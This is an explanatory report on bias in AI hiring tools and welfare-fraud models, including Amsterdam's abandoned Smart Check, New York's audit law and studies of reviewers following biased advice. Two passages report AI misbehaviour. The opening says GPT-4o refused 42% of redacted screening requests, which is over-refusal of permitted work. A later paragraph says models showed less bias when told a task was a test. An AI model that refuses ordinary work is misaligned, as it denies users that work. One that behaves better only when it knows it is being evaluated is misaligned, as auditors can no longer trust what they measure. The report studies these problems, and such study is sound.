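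Redaction can also cause refusals. When the team's software replaced each name with a placeholder for private information, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests, apparently because of its safety filter. If an employer's system treated a refusal as a rejection, redaction would eliminate many of the applicants it was meant to protect. The team tried only one wording of the instruction, so its failure is less conclusive.

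### What developers' own tests measure

Developers publish a *system card* for most major models, which reports how they tested the model. The only bias evaluation listed in OpenAI's July 2026 card for *GPT-5.6* concerns *first-person fairness*, meaning that the model should not treat its users differently because of who they are. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes the original study, which compared responses to users with different names across 66 tasks. The study focused on English, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

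The test can reveal whether a chatbot gives Emily and Greg different suggestions when they ask for career advice. But when a recruiter uses the model to screen Emily's application, the recruiter is the user, and the model could treat all recruiters alike while still ranking applicants by race.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 performed similarly to its earlier models on prompts about "bias and integrity". It described the later Mythos 5.1's results as mixed compared with Mythos 5's across a whole set of safety tests, not only those for bias. An employer could not tell from either statement how much a model favours one group of applicants over another.

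Independent testers often use BBQ, a public benchmark that covers traits including race, gender, disability and socio-economic status. According to QCRI's *BBQ*, each item describes two people who differ in one of these traits and then asks a multiple-choice question about them. An item might describe a rich man and a poor man leaving a shop and ask which of them stole something. If the text gives no evidence, the right answer is that nobody can tell. BBQ is one of the few tests to include social status, but its questions make the possible prejudice obvious. A recruiter's model usually assesses one applicant at a time, with no visible comparison between groups and no option to answer that it can't tell.

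A model may also behave better when it knows it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values influence their answers, for example when donations are at stake. Adding a sentence that said the task was a test greatly reduced this bias in almost all the models. The study did not compare demographic groups, and most models showed little sign of suspecting a test unless told. Still, an auditor who wants to know how a model treats applicants should make the test look like ordinary work.

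Independent hiring experiments are closer to real use than the developers' benchmarks, but their results go out of date quickly. Newer models have superseded all those tested by Karvonen and Marks, Arcuschin and colleagues, and Hoffstedde and colleagues, so the size and even the direction of the gaps may differ in the models employers use today.

### Choosing between the methods

The four ways of making a model ignore a trait differ in who can use them and in how they fail:

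| Method | Who can use it | Where it has worked | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Anyone who writes the prompt | Short, simple scenarios | Other details in the prompt can undo it |
| Redaction | Anyone who can edit the applications | Cases where only the name differed | Languages, hobbies and dialect still reveal the group |
| Training | Mainly the developer | Open expressions of prejudice | The model may still act on subtler cues, or overcorrect |
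| Internal editing | Anyone with access to the model's internal values | Realistic hiring prompts, for race and gender | It covers only the traits that someone has located, and can reduce ability |

Internal editing has the strongest evidence for hiring, though it comes mainly from one study of four models. An engineer can also adjust the strength of the edit, as in a related method that *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes. A stronger edit further reduces the influence of the trait but can make the model less accurate, so the engineer tries several values and measures both effects. *DSO* (2025), which applies a similar idea to models that read images as well as text, argues that retraining and instructions offer no comparable control. This is persuasive for retraining, which an engineer has to repeat for every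 new setting. But someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up, as with a credit model.

Training could in principle solve the problem for everyone who uses a model. A developer might train it on thousands of applications that differ only in a name and penalise any difference in its answers. But the model might learn to treat names equally and still respond to dialect or hobbies, much as GPT-4 learned to reject sexist statements but not to choose names evenly. Employers would also have to either test the model themselves or trust the developer's account of the result.

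Most employers can use only redaction and instructions. Both are cheap, and removing names is safer if the employer checks for refusals. With either method, the employer still needs to run matched pairs on the exact prompt that recruiters will use, with the real job description and company details, and to repeat the test whenever the prompt or model changes. The pairs should vary dialect, schools and hobbies as well as names. The employer should also test every output it relies on, because the same model may favour women for interviews and men for pay.

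An employer can also use the language model only to extract a few facts from each résumé, such as years of relevant experience and the certificates the job requires, rather than to judge who deserves an interview. A simple published rule can then score those facts. The model may still make more mistakes about some groups' résumés, but the employer can check each extracted fact against the original, and the final decision again depends on a table whose columns someone can inspect and delete.

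## Whether corrections and audits work once a system is in use

Amsterdam could inspect and remove the inputs to Smart Check, its model for checking welfare applications. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which was sex, age or nationality. The city consulted outside experts and welfare recipients, tested the model for bias and corrected what it found. When it then tried the model on real applicants, bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the city abandoned the model.

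### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the file to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the files it investigated, and treat groups more fairly. It expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

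The inputs included an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses. The city left out postcodes because they can act as proxies for ethnicity. It also chose a type of model whose calculations people can follow. The model gave each application a score and flagged those above 0.56.

The training labels were weaker than the inputs. They came from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that deciding whether a file deserved investigation was partly subjective. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training files were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

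In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council's objections led the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, which it considered disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city did not change its decision to build the model. Goelzer (2024), in *Slimme Check*, rightly credits the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm but omits its call to end the experiment.

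### The choice of fairness measure

The first model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants very differently:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Among applicants whose files were in order, the model flagged 44% of those who were non-Dutch and 26% of those who were Dutch. However, its flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants than for non-Dutch applicants.

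The city chose to equalise the last row, the *false positive share*, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a sensible harm to focus on, but the measure doesn't account for how many applicants in each group had correct files. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch files and 47% of the Dutch files deserved investigation. If the city wrongly flagged 15% of each group, its measure would show no bias, but a non-Dutch applicant with a correct file would have a 37% chance of a needless investigation, compared with 28% for a Dutch one.

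### A correction that seemed to work

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the files it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people of Western nationality, and men 14% more often than women. Unusually, the city also checked its caseworkers for bias and found the opposite pattern, with women and Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often.

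The city then reweighed the training data and retrained the model. It gave past files that had deserved investigation less weight if the applicant was non-Western and more if the applicant was Western. It did the reverse for files that had been in order. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

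But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the retrained model still wrongly flagged men more often, and that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results by migration background would not guarantee equal results for, say, migrant women.

### The pilot

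In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also sent more people to investigators than before, and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking out files with errors. In November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

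Pulitzer Center reports that during the pilot a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model replaced the caseworker's screening, which left the city with no current human results for comparison. The city calculated the group figures itself because privacy law kept it from sharing individual files. When it repeated parts of its earlier analysis, it could not reproduce the numbers exactly, though the broad results were the same.

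### Why the bias reversed

Nobody has established the cause, but one possibility is the correction itself. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated data with accurate labels and compared models trained with and without reweighing. In one setting, a minority made up a fifth of the data and had a base rate of 13.5%, against 10% for everyone else. Reweighing narrowed the gap in false negative rates, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority, whose false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so an engineer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem. Decision trees had almost no gap without reweighing, but with it they had a gap of 4.3 percentage points in the opposite direction.

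Reweighing pulls each group's predicted risk towards the overall average, and the smaller group usually moves more because it starts further away. In Amsterdam this would have lowered the scores of non-Western applicants and raised those of Western ones, which fits the reversal by nationality. But the simulated models received each person's group as an input, and Smart Check did not. Overcorrection also does not explain why the retrained model looked balanced on the earlier applications, or why the gap between men and women reversed even though the city had not reweighed by sex.

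A second possible cause is the difference between the training files and real applications. A model trained on files of which half deserve investigation will overestimate how often real applications do, and Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low for the pilot. This is the best explanation for the excess of investigations, which the city could have fixed by raising the cut-off. It does not by itself explain why the errors shifted to other groups. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021, or investigators may have judged files differently once their findings had consequences.

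Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. Even if the model were equally likely to err about both, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in 13. The city would have needed about 4,000 applications for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Its project manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, which was reasonable on these numbers, provided that the model's mistakes did not harm applicants in the meantime.

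### Whether one measure must get worse when another improves

Lighthouse Reports also found that reweighing narrowed the gap in false positive rates but substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates. It calls this trade-off "mathematically guaranteed" where base rates differ, which overstates the impossibility results. They imply that an imperfect model can't equalise the false discovery rate, the false positive rate and the false negative rate all at once when base rates differ, but not that narrowing the gap on one measure always widens it on another.

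The city's own figures provide a counterexample. Imagine a better model that still finds every error the first one found but makes half as many false positives in each group:

| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 points | 16.5 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 4.7 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |

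All three gaps shrink, and the gap in false negative rates stays the same. Reweighing could not achieve this because it added no information about who had made a mistake. Better labels or more relevant inputs might have. A city that believes reducing one gap always widens another may stop looking for such labels and inputs.

### New York's compulsory audits

Amsterdam found its problem through a voluntary check, but New York City requires employers to check. Its Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, bars them from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools that have not had a bias audit within the past year, according to city council testimony by Mayuga (2025), who heads the agency that enforces the law. An independent auditor must do the audit, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day.

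The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group by dividing that group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as under the four-fifths rule. The law requires these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. It sets no minimum ratio, not even four-fifths, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but the employer may use the scores very differently. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

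*Null Compliance* (2024) reports finding an audit on only about 5% of 391 employers' websites. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. In the audits found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have concluded that the law did not apply to them.

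Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every published audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, so an audit can be among the 53% even if most of its ratios are above 0.8.

The audits were often poor. An employer may rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so its audit may include few or none of its own applicants. Some auditors used test data instead, and in at least one case a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, which can change the results. Suppose a tool selects half of the men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If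 all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, it selected 45 of 150 women and the ratio is 0.6. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the ratio is about 1.27. On extreme assumptions like these, Gerchick and colleagues calculate that 70% of the audits' ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others in sex and race, the figure is 28%.

Enforcement has been weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's Comptroller, the state's chief financial auditor, reviewed the city agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the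 calls never reached the agency. The agency has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### What an audit of the whole process finds

Audits under Local Law 144 test a tool, not the other stages of hiring. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined every stage at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 records that each match a candidate with a vacancy. Staff search TalentClue, a commercial platform, for suitable people, then draw up a shortlist for the employer. Between 2017 and 2022, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant.

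The overall figures did not show gaps at the shortlisting stage. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, staff shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.79. The ratio was 0.76 for full-time jobs and slightly above 1 for part-time jobs. The data included no one aged 55 or over, though this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach or select them, or someone may have removed their records.

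The audit can't show who caused these gaps. It had no data on candidates' skills or experience, and 24% of the records had no gender listed. The platform lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody records which filters they use, and its maker did not disclose how it ranks people. An auditor with only the software or only the hiring totals would have missed most of this.

The shortlisting gap between men and women also shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, without any known correction. Part of this may be due to the fall in shortlisting rates for everyone, from about 18% to 9%. A single audit would have found a large or small gap depending on the year, which Galdón-Clavell gives as a reason for continuous monitoring. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, an auditing firm that might benefit if such monitoring were required, but Amsterdam's reversal within about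 two years supports the same conclusion.

### Whether human reviewers catch the bias

Organisations often respond to worries about bias by promising that a person will make the final decision. *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's public entry for its model in the Dutch Algorithm Register, describes how one employee would check whether a flagged file deserved investigation, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit. Staff were also trained not to trust the model too much. These safeguards could prevent a wrongful refusal, but they could not undo a needless investigation, which was the harm the city had set out to reduce.

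The largest experiment on biased hiring advice suggests that human reviewers may correct little of the bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 Americans recruited online a series of hiring tasks. In each, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Without advice, or with even-handed advice, participants favoured neither group. When simulated AI recommended only the White candidates for a high-status job, participants picked a White majority 90% of the time. When it recommended only the non-White candidates, participants favoured them just as often.

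The 90% figure comes from the most extreme condition, where participants resisted slightly because the advice favoured one group every time. When the advice was moderately biased, modelled on real systems, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations. Even people who rated the advice as poor shifted towards it in some conditions.

The candidates were equally good, and anyone who chose three of them had to favour one group, so the advice worked partly as a tie-breaker. The result does not show that recruiters would reject a better candidate on a computer's advice. But real shortlists contain many near-ties, and a tool that always breaks them in favour of one group can exclude another without anyone making an obvious mistake.

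Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree on whether people amplify or reduce a system's bias. The doctors in the 2019 American hospital study corrected for some of their software's bias, but they enrolled only slightly more Black patients than a random choice among patients with similar scores would have. In the hiring experiment, participants who first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status seemed to choose candidates who defied the stereotype about 13% more often, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant. Human review is therefore worth having to catch individual errors, but it is a poor way to correct a consistent pattern of bias.

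Reviewers might do better if they recorded a judgement before seeing the recommendation, since participants chose evenly when they had no advice. This takes time, though, and the software is usually meant to save time. Either way, an auditor needs to compare the final decisions across groups as well as the recommendations.

### Monitoring, appeal and withdrawal

A test like Amsterdam's first, in which experts checked flagged files without consequences for anyone, is a good way to begin any launch. The city should have repeated it with the corrected model on new applications before letting the results affect people. During that test, caseworkers should have screened the same applications without seeing the scores, so that the city could tell a change in the model's behaviour from a change in the applicants. Investigators also need to check a random sample of unflagged files to find out whom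 the model misses.

Once the system is in use, the organisation should measure several kinds of error at every stage and include groups it has not tried to correct for, such as the parents in Amsterdam. It should also report how much data is missing and how large a gap between groups could arise by chance. Without these checks, a biased rule can stay in use for a long time. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) concludes that the Dutch education agency's simple risk profile contributed to indirect discrimination from 2012 to 2023. It also presents a way to search for bias without data on people's demographic groups, which could help organisations that are not allowed to collect such data.

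Article 72 of the EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their use. But as Galdón-Clavell notes, much of the necessary data, such as who reached a shortlist, belongs to the organisations that use the systems. Buyers should therefore specify in the contract who will measure the results and what information the supplier must disclose. Barcelona Activa could not obtain such information about its own platform.

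Appeals can correct mistakes about individuals, but not a bias that appears only across many cases. The public entry for Smart Check describes the three employees but no way for an applicant to contest a flag. People need to know that a model flagged them and why, and they need to be able to reach someone with the authority to stop the investigation. The organisation should also count successful appeals by group, although people who distrust the authorities may not appeal.

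Organisations should set the rule for stopping a system before they launch it. *Fair profiling with algorithms* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a guide that helps officials decide what bias test result they would accept. A city might commit to suspending a model if it wrongly flags one group at least 1.25 times as often as another and chance is an unlikely explanation, or if it finds errors no more often than random checks do. Someone outside the project team should apply the rule, because the team may want to continue, as it did in Amsterdam until a politician refused.

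A stopping rule also has to specify what will replace the system. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who, according to the city's analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on their bias but has postponed it several times. Withdrawing Smart Check was still right, because the model was no more effective than the caseworkers and sent more people to investigators. But applicants now face a process that the city knows is biased and, unlike the model, has never tried to correct.
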